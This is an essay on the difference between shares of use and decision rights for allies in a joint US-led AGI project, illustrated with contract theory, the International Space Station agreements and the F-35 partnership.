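# A share of use or a part in decisions: what allies could get for contributing to a US-led AGI project

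## What a share of use is, what a decision right is, and how they differ

Governments sometimes jointly build facilities that none of them wants to pay for alone, such as a space station or an experimental fusion reactor. Usually one country, the lead state, hosts the project, directs it or pays most of its cost. The others contribute money or provide components, services, sites or staff, which are called in-kind contributions. In return, a contributor may receive a share of what the facility produces, a part in decisions about it, or both.

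The same choice arises for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do. Several writers, including Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, have proposed that the United States develop advanced AI jointly with its allies.

Suppose an ally pays for a tenth of a large data centre in the United States. In return, it could receive a tenth of the computing time, to use as it likes. This is a utilization share, a right to a stated portion of what a facility produces or makes available. The ally could instead receive a seat on the board that decides which AI models the centre trains and which of them it releases. That seat carries a decision right, a right to help decide, or to block, how the partners build, run or use the facility.

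An ally that holds only computing time can run its hospitals' software in its own hours without asking anyone, but it cannot stop the lead state from using the other nine tenths to train a system that the ally thinks is dangerous. An ally that holds only the seat can argue against that system and may be able to block it, but doing so gets it no computing time.

*Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) draws this distinction for fisheries. It separates the right to enter a fishing ground and take fish from the right to set the rules for doing so, and calls people who hold only the first right "authorized users". Alaska's salmon and herring fishers are an example. A state commission fixes the number of permits and can issue more or buy some back. Fishers may sell their permits freely but have no direct part in writing the rules that make the permits valuable.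 In Newfoundland's cod-trap fisheries, by contrast, local fishermen sit on the committee that runs the lottery for fishing spots.

Spruyt (2009), in *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America*, applies a similar division to states. The holder of a use right gets the benefits and bears the costs of an asset, while the holder of a control right decides what happens to it, including whether to sell or destroy it. One state can hold the use right while another keeps the control right.

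### Grades of voice

Decision rights vary widely in strength. The best-known scale comes from American city politics. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks the ways officials involved poor residents in federal programmes on eight rungs, from manipulation up to citizen control. Those residents had far less power than an allied government with its own treasury and army, and Arnstein warned that real cases might need 150 rungs. For joint facilities, six grades cover most decision rights.

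The lowest is information, where the lead state tells the ally what it is doing. Arnstein describes a planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, where Black representatives noted that four of six proposed playgrounds would go to the white half of a neighbourhood. A city official answered with a long technical account of land costs, and the residents, who had plenty of information but no way to use it, endorsed the plan.

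Consultation adds a hearing before the decision, but no power to change it. France and Spain disagreed over this limit in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)*, which an arbitral tribunal decided in 1957. France wanted to dam a lake in the Pyrenees and divert its water to generate electricity. An 1866 agreement obliged it to notify the Spanish authorities of works that might change a shared river, so that people downstream could lodge claims. The two governments discussed the scheme in joint commissions from 1949 to 1955, and France moved from returning part of the diverted water to returning all of it. In November 1955 France agreed to one last commission, but announced that it would be free to act again after three months. Spain maintained that the works could not begin without its agreement, but the tribunal found for France.

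Next is a vote that the other members can outnumber. Arnstein classed a few seats on a board with a hostile majority as "placation", still a form of tokenism. The value of such a vote depends on the voting rule. Many joint bodies weight members' votes, usually by contribution or use. If the ally in the example holds 10 percent of the votes, the lead state holds 60 percent and a simple majority decides, the ally's vote never changes a result. If a decision needs more than 90 percent, the ally can block it alone.

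A veto is one member's power to block a decision, whatever the others want. The tribunal in the *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* reasoned that a duty to obtain prior agreement amounts to a "right of veto", because the state that would normally decide loses its right to act alone. This is a major concession, and the tribunal noted that international courts are slow to find that a state has made it. A veto also only lets its holder block decisions, so an ally could use it to keep a model off the market but not to make the board train a different one.

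An ally could instead have sole authority over one part of the project. For example, it might build and run the centre's safety-testing laboratory and decide everything inside it without a vote. How much influence this gives the ally over the rest of the project depends on whether the project can continue without the laboratory.

Finally, a partner may have the physical power to stop the work, for instance because the electricity comes from its grid. It doesn't need a treaty to grant this power, and it would keep the power even if a treaty forbade its use. But the power is crude, because an ally that cuts the electricity also shuts down its own one-tenth share.

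### Who decides what the agreement left out

The grades describe powers that partners can write down in advance, but much of what happens in a long project falls outside the agreement. Economists call such agreements incomplete contracts, and incomplete contract theory explains why a promised share can lose value without anyone breaking the promise.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then learns that a further print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover a second run, so whoever owns the press decides. Grossman and Hart expect the two sides to agree on terms and print the books. But a printer that owns the press can refuse, and will therefore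 get a larger share of the gain. Residual rights mostly affect who profits from events the contract did not cover.

An agreement might guarantee an ally a tenth of a data centre's computing hours. If the lead state moved its most important training to a new building with faster chips five years later, the ally would still receive every hour it paid for, but on machines that mattered less each year. Whoever decides about upgrades could therefore change the value of the ally's share.

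It also matters who can exclude whom. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce an owner's residual control to the power to exclude others from the asset. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to one rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. An even three-way split gives the chef 80, less than his training cost, so he doesn't train. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can bargain with the customer alone, because the skipper is replaceable. An even split then gives the chef 120, so he trains. An ally deciding whether to retrain its engineers for a single foreign facility faces the same problem as the chef.

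A contributor can arguably do without control. Hart and Moore point out that a claim on an asset's profits is separate from control over the asset, and that a firm which wants only part of another's profits can obtain it by contract if those profits are verifiable, meaning that an outsider such as a court could check them. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart 2017), Hart's Nobel lecture, describes what can happen when they are not. An investor puts money into a coal mine for a share of future profit, and the manager then pays herself a large salary or reinvests the earnings instead of distributing them. Votes or ownership would let the investor intervene. A share of computing hours is easier to verify than a share of profit because hours are easy to meter, but it is much harder to specify in a contract what those hours can accomplish.

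Giving the contributor more control also has a drawback. In Hart's account, a manager who needs an investor's permission for every improvement has less reason to think of any. One solution is to make control depend on events. Hart cites research on venture capital contracts that give investors control of the board if the company's earnings or net worth fall below a set level. A treaty could in principle set similar conditions for an ally's seat.

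These models come from business, where courts enforce whatever the parties did write down. Governments can rarely count on courts to enforce their agreements, so possession probably matters more between them. Spruyt argues that the holder of residual rights has the advantage whenever states renegotiate, and that this advantage can outweigh raw power. His main example is American military bases in much weaker countries. Uzbekistan held the residual rights over one such base and expelled the United States from it in July 2005, after Russia signalled that it would offer a less intrusive security relationship. Spruyt also argues that small states will hesitate to sign open-ended agreements with strong ones unless the strong state limits its own freedom to act, for instance by giving the residual rights to a third party.

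### Formal and real authority

A partner with a clear right to decide may still not control the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, who has real authority depends on who has information. A superior can overrule a subordinate's proposal at any time, and does so when she understands the options and prefers another. When she does not understand them, she approves the proposal because her own choice might turn out worse, which is sensible as long as their interests overlap to some degree.

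In an invented example, the board of the data centre has all the formal authority but has time to understand only one decision in five, while the staff who draft the proposals understand nine in ten. The board's preference prevails in 20 percent of cases. The staff's preference prevails in the 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9) that they understand and the board does not. In the remaining 8 percent, neither understands the decision and nothing goes ahead.

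Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and a fast-moving AI project would have most of them: overloaded superiors, urgent decisions, and several superiors who must agree before they can intervene. An ally's delegate who first sees test results at the meeting where the board votes on them is poorly placed to object. A right to place staff inside the project may therefore be worth more than its formal terms suggest.

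### Hold-up power and the obsolescing bargain

Contributors can also get their way through hold-up power, which is leverage from being able to delay or withhold something the project cannot quickly replace. Hart's standard case is a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years later, the plant needs coal with less ash, a change the contract does not cover. The mine's owner can charge a high price for it because hauling coal from elsewhere would cost the plant even more.

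This kind of leverage tends to shift over time. The economist Raymond Vernon described the pattern, now known as the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book on multinational companies. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, explain that a host government offers a company good terms at first because the company can choose among countries. Once the company has sunk its money into a mine, which it cannot move, the host raises taxes or seizes the property. As Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, summarises Vernon's later account, hosts begin to ask, "What have you done for me lately?" An ally in a joint facility is in the company's position, so its leverage is greatest just before it contributes.

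The evidence for the pattern is mixed. The pattern fits the nationalisations of the early 1970s, though even then companies fared differently. When Chile took over its copper mines in 1971, the American firm Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda had no allies within Chile and received nothing. Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987) covers 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining explained their relations with host governments well, but they did not steadily lose leverage as mining companies had. Eden and colleagues give a likely reason: a manufacturer that keeps bringing new technology or investment keeps its host dependent. Carmakers in Mexico even gained leverage after setting up there.

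So for the ally in the example, the form of the contribution matters as much as its size. Cash paid in the first year gives the ally influence over the terms of the agreement, but little afterwards. If the ally instead supplies something the centre needs every year, such as specialised staff, replacement parts or electricity, it can keep its influence for as long as the lead state has no other supplier.

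### The decisions an AGI project would face

"A say in the project" could mean a say in any of at least seven decisions:

- **Starting a training run.** Someone has to settle which model to train, how large to make it and when to begin. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually approve the largest runs in advance, as they do rocket launches.
- **Setting the model's goals and rules.** These cover what the model should pursue, what it should refuse and whose instructions prevail when they conflict.
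- **Judging safety tests.** The partners need to agree on who runs the tests and what result counts as a failure.
- **Deploying the model.** This means choosing who may use it and for what. In Belfield's scheme a regulator could demand more tests or further training first.
- **Releasing or copying the model weights.** Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds a copy and enough computers can run it. No later vote can recall a copy.
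- **Military use.** One partner may want to put the model to work in weapons or intelligence while another objects.
- **Pausing.** Someone must be able to order a halt, and someone must decide when work resumes.

Belfield's suggestions concern governments that regulate companies, but partners in a joint project would have to answer the same questions among themselves. A tenth of the computing time gives an ally no say in any of the seven decisions. Several of them could still affect how useful that time is, most obviously a decision not to let the ally run the best model.

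### Four questions for any partnership

Four questions help show what a contributor actually got from a joint project: what it contributed, what use the agreement promised it, what say in decisions the agreement promised it, and who prevailed when the partners disagreed.

The last question is there because formal authority can differ from real authority. Years of unanimous votes could reflect an equal partnership or one in which the smaller members never bothered to object. Open disputes are better evidence, but they don't show all of an ally's influence, because a veto that was never used may still have kept the lead state from proposing what it knew the ally would block. The International Space Station, the F-35 fighter, Europe's shared supercomputers, the satellite organisation Intelsat, the fusion project ITER and the wartime atomic bomb project all have founding agreements that we can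 compare with what the partners later did.

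## The International Space Station: fixed shares of use, final decisions with NASA

The International Space Station is a research laboratory in low Earth orbit that the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries built together. In January 1984, President Reagan directed the US space agency, NASA, to develop a permanently crewed space station within a decade and invited friendly countries to take part. Canada, Japan and members of the European Space Agency (ESA) signed the first agreements with the United States in September 1988. In December 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, the partners invited Russia to join. Russia and the other partners signed new agreements in January 1998, and the first module reached orbit later that year.

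Most contributions were in kind. Under the 1998 plan, NASA would provide the station's frame, living quarters, a laboratory and most of the electricity. Japan and ESA would each provide a laboratory, and Canada would provide the robotic arms that assemble and service the station. Russia would provide a second set of living quarters, supply ships, the crew's escape craft and the engines that keep the station in orbit.

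Two layers of agreements set out the partners' rights. The upper layer, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), is an agreement among all the governments that sets out principles. The lower layer consists of four memoranda, each between NASA and one other partner, which contain the percentages and the decision rules. Cline, Finarelli and colleagues (2015), in *Structuring Future International Cooperation*, a paper that dates from about 2002, recall that negotiators pictured a wheel, with the United States as the hub, the memoranda as the spokes and the intergovernmental agreement as the rim. NASA could therefore settle management and voting with one partner at a time, and the others could form coalitions against it only in the talks on the intergovernmental agreement.

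### How hardware earned use

Article 1 of the intergovernmental agreement gives partners rights to use the station and a part in managing it in return for providing hardware. A country cannot simply pay to become a partner. Brazil, for example, took part through an arrangement with NASA, which could offer it only a portion of NASA's own share.

Under Article 5, each partner keeps jurisdiction and control over the modules it registers and over its own nationals aboard, subject to the rest of the agreement. An invention that an American astronaut makes in the Japanese laboratory therefore counts as made in Japan for patent law.

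Article 9 separates laboratories, which it calls user elements, from infrastructure, which produces the power and services that laboratories need. A partner that provides a laboratory keeps the use of it, except for a fixed share that goes to the partners whose infrastructure supports it. Japan's laboratory cannot run on its own, so Japan gives up some of its laboratory space in exchange for power and services.

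Under NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Japan, Japan keeps 51 percent of the experiment space in its laboratory, NASA gets 46.7 percent and Canada gets 2.3 percent. In return, Japan receives 12.8 percent of the power and crew time that remain for research outside the Russian part of the station. The experiment space in ESA's laboratory is split the same way.

| Partner | Power and crew time outside the Russian segment | Space in Japan's laboratory | Space in ESA's laboratory |
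|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 76.6% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Japan | 12.8% | 51% | none |
| ESA | 8.3% | none | 51% |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

NASA also keeps 97.7 percent of its own laboratory space, and Canada gets the other 2.3 percent. Canada has no laboratory, so its entire claim to experiment space comes from the robotic arms it contributed.

The percentages also determine how the partners split costs. Japan must cover 12.8 percent of the operating costs that the four non-Russian partners share, which include mission control and the delivery of crew supplies. If a partner fails to meet its obligations, the others can discuss cutting its share. Japan's rights and its obligation to pay begin only when its laboratory is in orbit and fitted out.

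Partners may barter or sell any portion of their shares on any terms both sides accept. They also use barter to settle debts, because governments dislike sending public money abroad. ESA needed the US Space Shuttle to launch its laboratory, so it paid European companies to build two connecting modules for NASA. Cline and colleagues stress that the partners did not match these trades dollar for dollar, and only had to agree that the two sides of a trade seemed equal.

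In a similar exchange for its own Shuttle launches, Japan promised NASA a module with a centrifuge for biology experiments, some other equipment and a rocket launch. The centrifuge module counts as an American element. Japan would not gain a right to use it by building it, because hardware that a partner provides to settle a debt does not also earn that partner a share of use.

### Japan's share in an ordinary week

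Suppose the four non-Russian partners have 35 hours of crew time left for research in one week (an invented figure). Japan's 12.8 percent share gives it about 4.5 hours. NASA gets 26.8 hours, ESA 2.9 and Canada 0.8.

Japan may use its crew time in any module, because the memorandum allocates the hours to the partner rather than to the laboratory. If Japan's laboratory had ten equal places for experiments, Japan would control 5.1 of them. If it divided its 4.48 weekly hours of crew time evenly, each place would get about 53 minutes a week. Japan might prefer more crew time to more space, and could offer ESA one place in exchange for an hour a week. It would then have 5.48 hours for 4.1 places, or about 80 minutes each.

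Japan can also claim room on cargo flights to get its experiments into orbit, and capacity on the links that carry data to the ground, in proportion to its share. It chooses its own users. Each partner submits a plan for its share five years ahead, which is approved automatically if it stays within the partner's allocation and does not clash with anyone else's plan. The exceptions are uses that raise the peaceful-purposes question and uses by outsiders. Every partner must agree before a country outside the partnership, or a company from one, can use a laboratory.

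The 35 hours are what remains after the crew has maintained the station. If repairs took another ten hours, Japan's share would fall to 3.2 hours without anyone breaking a promise. Decisions in Washington can also reduce what the partners receive. Around 2002, the United States cut the station's planned capabilities to save money. The other partners objected, but the percentages they held under the memoranda gave them no power to stop it.

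The shares also do not extend to everything that partners might add later, because Article 14 of the intergovernmental agreement gives partners no rights in new capabilities beyond the listed hardware. The United States can veto any addition, as can any other partner whose modules or spacecraft it would affect. If the United States added a better laboratory, Japan would keep 51 percent of its old one and would have to negotiate for anything in the new one. The ally whose computing hours are tied to an old data centre has a similar problem.

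### What happens when consensus fails

The five partners plan the station's operation through a Multilateral Coordination Board, which NASA chairs. Each partner has a representative on the board, and there is no weighted voting. Article 7 of the intergovernmental agreement makes consensus the goal, but the chair may decide if the board cannot reach consensus in the time required.

The memorandum also protects the other partners inside their own modules. Without this protection, they would have little more than consultation. A partner that disputes the chair's decision can demand consultations and, while these run, may decline to carry out the decision on its own hardware. Suppose NASA's chair ordered every laboratory to change its cooling schedule. Japan could leave its own laboratory unchanged during the dispute, but it could not stop NASA from changing the American one. The memorandum sets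 no deadline for consultations, so Japan could perhaps hold out for a long time.

A similar rule applies to design. NASA chairs the board that controls the station's configuration, and Japan can appeal its decisions to a committee that NASA and Japan chair together. During the appeal, NASA may go ahead with its own modules, and Japan may hold off on its own. If a design question concerns only a non-American partner's module and the joint programme documents don't cover it, Article 7 lets that partner decide alone.

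There is no time for appeals in an emergency, so the partners agree on emergency procedures in advance and consult if something unforeseen happens. If they can't agree quickly enough, NASA makes the decisions needed to protect the crew and the station.

The chair cannot decide political questions. When partners disagree about an issue that is not mainly technical or programmatic, they consult, first through officials and then through the heads of their agencies. After that, any partner can call for talks between governments. Mediation and arbitration require the agreement of the partners in the dispute. A political dispute can therefore end without a decision, which leaves each partner with the modules and vehicles it already controls. The memorandum also provides no way to settle whether a question is political. This matters because NASA can win a technical dispute by waiting for consensus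 to fail.

The board cannot alter rights that the memorandum specifically grants. The board's NASA chair could overrule Japan on a schedule, but could not use that power to cut Japan's share of use from 12.8 to 10 percent. The agreements protect a partner's share much better than its influence over the station's operation.

Cline and colleagues report that the consensus rule worked very well in the early years and that NASA hardly ever had to decide alone. They had all worked on the programme for the United States, Canada or Europe, so they are well informed but not impartial. The other partners may also have given way because they knew that NASA could decide anyway.

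### The dispute over military use

The most important rule on what partners may do aboard the station came from a dispute between the United States and its allies in the 1980s. They had long disagreed about the meaning of "peaceful purposes" in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The United States thought the phrase allowed non-aggressive military activities. Canada, Japan and the European governments wanted a civil station with no military-sponsored work.

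At first American officials played the issue down. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Use Space Station for 'Star Wars'* reported in December 1986 that Defense Department witnesses had told Congress the department had no interest in the station. By then, however, the department wanted the option of using it for military research, possibly including work on missile defence. An official argued that defence and intelligence agencies might find uses for the station over the next thirty years. According to the same report, the United States postponed the next round of talks to prepare a position under which Europe, Japan and Canada could not veto the department's participation.

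A presidential directive of February 1987, recorded in the National Security Council's *Guidance to the U.S. Delegation for Negotiations* (1987), set out the new position. American negotiators were to make the partners accept that the United States could use its own modules and Canada's robotic arms for national security without their consent. They were to let partners take part in decisions that affected them, but secure an explicit American power to decide alone where necessary. The station also had to be able to operate if every partner withdrew.

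Cline and colleagues write that the American negotiators knew the Defense Department would not change its position, even if the partnership dissolved. The allies would not accept the American definition of peaceful use. The compromise let each partner apply its own definition to the modules it supplied. Cline and colleagues say the governments put this compromise in side letters rather than in the agreement, but the 1998 text also contains a version of it. Under Article 9.3(b), the partner that provides an element decides whether a proposed use of that element is peaceful. It cannot use this power to stop another partner from using the station's shared resources.

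Japan could refuse to let NASA run a military experiment in the Japanese laboratory, even though NASA has the right to use 46.7 percent of it. If NASA moved the experiment to the American laboratory, Japan could not stop it by objecting to the use of the station's electricity or crew time. NASA likewise could not cut off power to the Japanese laboratory by claiming that an experiment there was not peaceful.

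Canada gained much less from this compromise because it contributed robotic arms that served the entire station, not a laboratory from which it could exclude military work. The memorandum counts the arms' services among the shared resources, so under the wording of Article 9.3(b), Canada could not prevent the arms from being used to support a military experiment elsewhere on the station. This is close to what the 1987 directive had asked for.

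The United States thus kept its freedom to use American modules for defence work, and Japan and ESA kept such work out of theirs. The compromise gave no ally a say over the station's overall purpose. The directive also called for the United States to be able to choose the crews for particular missions and to fly an all-American crew if necessary, but under the 1998 memoranda a panel assigns crews by consensus, and every partner has a right to provide astronauts.

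### Where Russia's greater influence came from

Russia got better terms than the allies that had joined ten years earlier. NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Russian Space Agency lets Russia keep all the experiment space in its own modules and all the resources it produces, apart from the power and services it agreed to exchange with NASA. Russia would have three places in a crew of seven, while NASA, Japan, ESA and Canada shared the other four. While the crew numbered three, NASA and Russia would each start with half of the places, and their shares would stay equal once the other partners' astronauts began to fly. Moscow's control centre performs command functions for the whole station alongside NASA's centre in Houston, to the extent that the two agencies agree.

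The negotiators gave up trying to put Russia into the cost formula because prices in its emerging market economy were too hard to compare with Western ones, and because it could barely make payments. Russia instead covered its share of common costs through the services it performed, an arrangement that participants called "keep what you bring".

None of this came from Russia having a stronger vote. The Russian memorandum has the same decision rule as the Japanese one: five representatives seek consensus, and NASA's chair may decide a technical question if they fail to reach it. Like Japan, Russia can dispute a decision and decline to carry it out on its own hardware, but it has no additional veto over the board.

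The difference lay in what Russia supplied. Its vehicles and modules would push the station back up as it lost altitude, help control its orientation, bring propellant and carry three people home in an emergency. When American officials first designed the partnership, they kept every foreign contribution except Canada's arm off the critical path, the set of components without which the project cannot be completed. By 1993 the US Congress had almost cancelled the station over its cost, and Russia's experience offered a way to save it. Many in Congress tried to keep Russia off the critical path, but the programme still depended on Russia. Cline and colleagues conclude that this role gave Russia the leverage to bargain hard and win a "senior seat at the table".

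Their account is good evidence that NASA's dependence on Russia mattered, but Russia had other advantages. It had run space stations for years, and President Clinton wanted the project to demonstrate cooperation with the former enemy. Russia might therefore have won generous terms even if NASA had not needed its engines. Russia also depended on NASA, which had agreed to supplement Russia's electricity supply and launch a large Russian power module.

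Canada's experience helps to distinguish between these explanations. The robotic arm was essential to assembling the station, so Canada might have had some of the same hold-up power. In 1994 a new Canadian government, under pressure to cut its deficit, came close to leaving the programme. But the 1987 directive had already required American negotiators to obtain control over the hardware that the American core station needed, and to secure a way of acquiring Canada's equipment if Canada withdrew.

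Article 28 of the 1998 agreement contains such a provision. If Canada leaves, it must ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian elements, and must hand over whatever hardware, drawings, software and spare parts the United States requests. The two governments would then negotiate compensation for the elements transferred. The article has no such clause for Russia. Even with one, drawings and spare parts would be a poor substitute for a foreign industry that regularly launches new spacecraft. Supplying something essential seems to have given a partner lasting leverage only when the lead state could not take over the supply.

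Crew rescue is an example of this leverage. The United States planned its own rescue vehicle for a crew of seven but deferred it because of budget problems. An agreement between the two countries' space agencies let NASA ask Russia for extra Soyuz capsules to support a crew of six, in return for compensation they had yet to negotiate. The longer NASA went without its own vehicle, the stronger Russia's position would be in negotiating the price.

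### Dennis Tito's flight

In 2001 Russia and the other four partners disagreed openly about whether an American businessman, Dennis Tito, could visit the station. Tito had paid for a trip to Mir, Russia's older station. When Russia decided to scrap Mir, it offered him a spare seat on an April Soyuz flight to the new station. He was paying $20 million, and Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian space agency, told SpaceNews that the sale would help Russia pay for its station commitments.

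The other partners objected that Tito had not completed the training in their draft guidelines, that the crew would be too busy with assembly work, and that the legal arrangements were not ready. NASA proposed that he fly in October instead, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Space squabble*. SpaceDaily's *End of Mir Gives Way To ISS Impasse* (2001) reported that in March his Russian crewmates boycotted their training in Houston in support of him until Moscow ordered them back to work.

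On 20 April, eight days before the launch, Russia asked the coordination board for an exemption. The board granted it unanimously on 24 April, after about four months of opposition. Its decision paper, issued that day, describes the outcome as a consensus (Multilateral Coordination Board, 2001), but Brown (2001) wrote in *NASA loses bid to stop joyride flight of Dennis Tito* that the NASA-led panel had been "faced with no options".

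The rules gave NASA a strong position, but it would have been hard to use. The panel that approves crews works by consensus, so any partner could withhold agreement. If the board then failed to agree, its NASA chair could have tried to treat the matter as a safety question and refuse. But Russia could have disputed the refusal and declined to apply it to its own spacecraft and modules. NASA could also hardly stop the launch to keep one passenger off it, because it needed the new capsule. Soyuz capsules can stay in orbit only for a limited time, and this one was to replace the crew's lifeboat.

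The agreements offered little guidance because they were written for crew members who would help operate or use the station, and nobody had planned for a paying visitor. The decision fell to the owner, as with Grossman and Hart's printing press, and Russia owned the spacecraft, the seat and the modules where Tito would mostly stay.

The other partners did win conditions on Tito's visit. He needed a crew escort to enter the American modules, and he had to accept extra safety training and liability arrangements. NASA postponed major maintenance and testing of the station's new robotic arm until after he left, without charging Russia or Tito for the disruption. NASA controlled how he could move around its own part of the station, but Russia decided whether he flew.

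Russia also agreed to common rules for later visitors. The partners published these rules in January 2002, including criteria for selecting, training and certifying everyone who travels to the station. That April they applied the rules to the next paying visitor, a South African who also arrived on a Soyuz.

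## The F-35 fighter: graded partnership and access that can be withdrawn

Belfield suggests the F-35, a stealth fighter built by the American company Lockheed Martin, as a model for allied work on AI. Each partner in the programme gets its own aircraft, whereas the space station's partners share a single facility. Eight countries joined the United States in developing the F-35, then called the Joint Strike Fighter: Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Canada.

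The partners' defence ministries signed a separate memorandum of understanding for each phase of the programme, and a country that took part in one phase had no guaranteed place in the next. The memorandum on production, maintenance and later upgrades dates from 2006 and runs until 2052, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit.

### What each level of payment bought

Countries could join the development phase, which began in 2001, at one of three levels, depending on how much they paid. The figures below exclude contributions in kind and come from *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

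| Country | Level | Payment for development ($ million) | Share of development cost | Planned purchases (aircraft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | I | 2,056 | 6.2% | 150 |
| Italy | II | 1,028 | 3.1% | 131 |
| Netherlands | II | 800 | 2.4% | 85 |
| Turkey | III | 175 | 0.5% | 100 |
| Australia | III | 144 | 0.4% | 100 |
| Norway | III | 122 | 0.4% | 48 |
| Denmark | III | 110 | 0.3% | 48 |
| Canada | III | 100 | 0.3% | 60 |
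| United States | lead state | 28,565 | 86.3% | 2,443 |

In return for its money, Britain got ten posts in the programme office, some of them senior. British officials helped set the aircraft's requirements and decide when to give up performance to save money. The final requirements included British military needs. British officials also took part in choosing between Lockheed Martin and Boeing.

A Level III partner got one post and no direct vote on requirements. Turkey planned to buy more aircraft than the Netherlands but paid less than a quarter as much towards development, so it ranked lower. A partner's early influence depended on what it paid at the start rather than how many aircraft it planned to buy.

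The prices were negotiable. The Pentagon wanted Britain to pay 10 percent of the development cost but settled for 6.2 percent in return for concessions on Britain's rights to dispose of project equipment and to make transfers and sales to other countries.

Every partner got some benefits, whatever its level. Partners' aircraft would come off the production line before those for later foreign customers. Partners might also receive a levy on sales to those customers, and avoid some or all of the development charge that the United States can add to the price of exported weapons. Partners' staff in the programme office could read most of its unclassified documents, though some files were open only to Americans.

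The agreements also protected partners from rising development costs. The estimate for the development phase grew from $21.2 billion in 1996 to $33.1 billion, and the partners did not have to pay any of the increase. The United States could not raise a partner's contribution without that partner's consent. But the partners would have to pay more for each finished aircraft if its price rose. They also had little control over delays. British officials told GAO that their new aircraft carrier, due in 2012, might be unable to carry out its missions if the fighters arrived late.

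Partners also wanted factory work. Many earlier joint weapons programmes gave each country contracts in proportion to its payment, which often raised costs. The F-35 partners mostly received a chance to compete for contracts instead. Section 7.6 of the production memorandum, which a Canadian official quoted in testimony published by openparliament.ca, bars any participant from imposing a requirement for "work sharing or other industrial or commercial compensation".

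Lockheed Martin did not follow this principle strictly. It signed agreements with some governments about the contracts their companies could bid for, and it promised at least one foreign company a fixed amount of work. Pentagon officials told GAO that the programme needed such agreements to keep political support in some countries. Most partners could also leave the development phase if their companies received too little work, which gave Lockheed Martin a reason to keep them satisfied.

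### The steering board and the decisions made in Washington

During production, the partners have met in the JSF Executive Steering Board, which has one representative from each country. Its *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008) let the Netherlands and the United States move some planned purchases to different years without changing their totals. All nine representatives, including Turkey's, signed to show their "mutual" consent. The timetable matters to every partner because a smaller yearly batch usually costs more per aircraft.

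On the engine, by contrast, the US Air Force made its choice before a planned discussion with the partners. It decided to upgrade the existing engine instead of buying a new design, and asked Congress for $254 million to begin. Defense One's *Can F-35 Engine Plan Get Foreign OK?* (2023) quotes Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, who ran the programme that year, as saying that the partners paid about 20 percent of development costs "and they get a vote". He said the board met twice a year to set priorities. Schmidt expected to discuss the engine choice that September with the partners, who already knew what their share of the cost would be.

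The partners might still have refused to pay, but they would have been responding to an American plan backed by American money. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, whoever prepares the proposals has much of the real authority, and on the F-35 that is mostly the United States. The F-35 Joint Program Office describes itself as the US government's representative and "implementing agency" for the production memorandum. According to Canadian testimony on openparliament.ca, when the office had about 1,700 staff, only 100 came from partner countries.

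American delays raised the Netherlands' costs. It bought two test aircraft to take part in joint operational trials and received them in 2013, but the trials did not start until 2015. The Netherlands Court of Audit lists hangar storage among the extra costs of the delay.

The United States also decides which technology may leave the country. It promised the partners aircraft as similar to its own as its National Disclosure Policy allowed, which sets what military information the government may release to each country. Lockheed Martin needed export approvals to share project data, invite foreign bids and carry out contracts. It received more than 400 during the early design competition, and GAO reported that the development phase might need over 1,000. A general licence approved in 2002 made routine exchanges with more than 200 foreign suppliers easier but excluded classified information and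 some sensitive data on stealth, radar and engines.

American departments, not the steering board, decide which technology to release to the partners. But some Pentagon officials told GAO that the programme's goals had influenced these decisions, and the programme requested exceptions to the disclosure policy so that allied aircraft would be closer to American ones. The partners obtained more technology this way, though the United States could still refuse the next request.

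### Britain's demand for operational sovereignty

In 2006, Britain tried to secure firmer access to technology before it signed the production memorandum. Lord Drayson, its minister for defence procurement, testified before Congress on 14 March. FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reported that British and Australian officials said they would not sign unless the United States guaranteed them the technology they needed to operate and maintain their aircraft. Drayson called the aim "operational sovereignty". Britain particularly wanted to be able to make urgent upgrades based on lessons from operations.

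Britain had chosen its moment well, because the United States wanted all eight partners to sign by December and Britain had not yet committed to buying any aircraft. Under the logic of the obsolescing bargain, it would never have more leverage. But it had already spent £560 million on the programme and was planning aircraft carriers around the fighter, so leaving would have hurt it too. The House of Commons Defence Committee tried to make the threat of leaving more believable. According to FlightGlobal, the committee recommended that the ministry move most of its effort and funding on the programme into a "Plan B" if it had no assurances by the end of the year.

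By then, President Bush and Prime Minister Blair had announced an agreement in principle. In their joint statement in May, they promised that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the aircraft and so keep operational sovereignty. Officials were still working out the details, according to FlightGlobal. Drayson signed the memorandum on 12 December, saying he had received the necessary assurances. According to DefenceTalk (2006), his ministry said these covered the technology Britain needed to operate the aircraft safely and to maintain, repair and upgrade it. Britain still did not commit to buying any of the aircraft.

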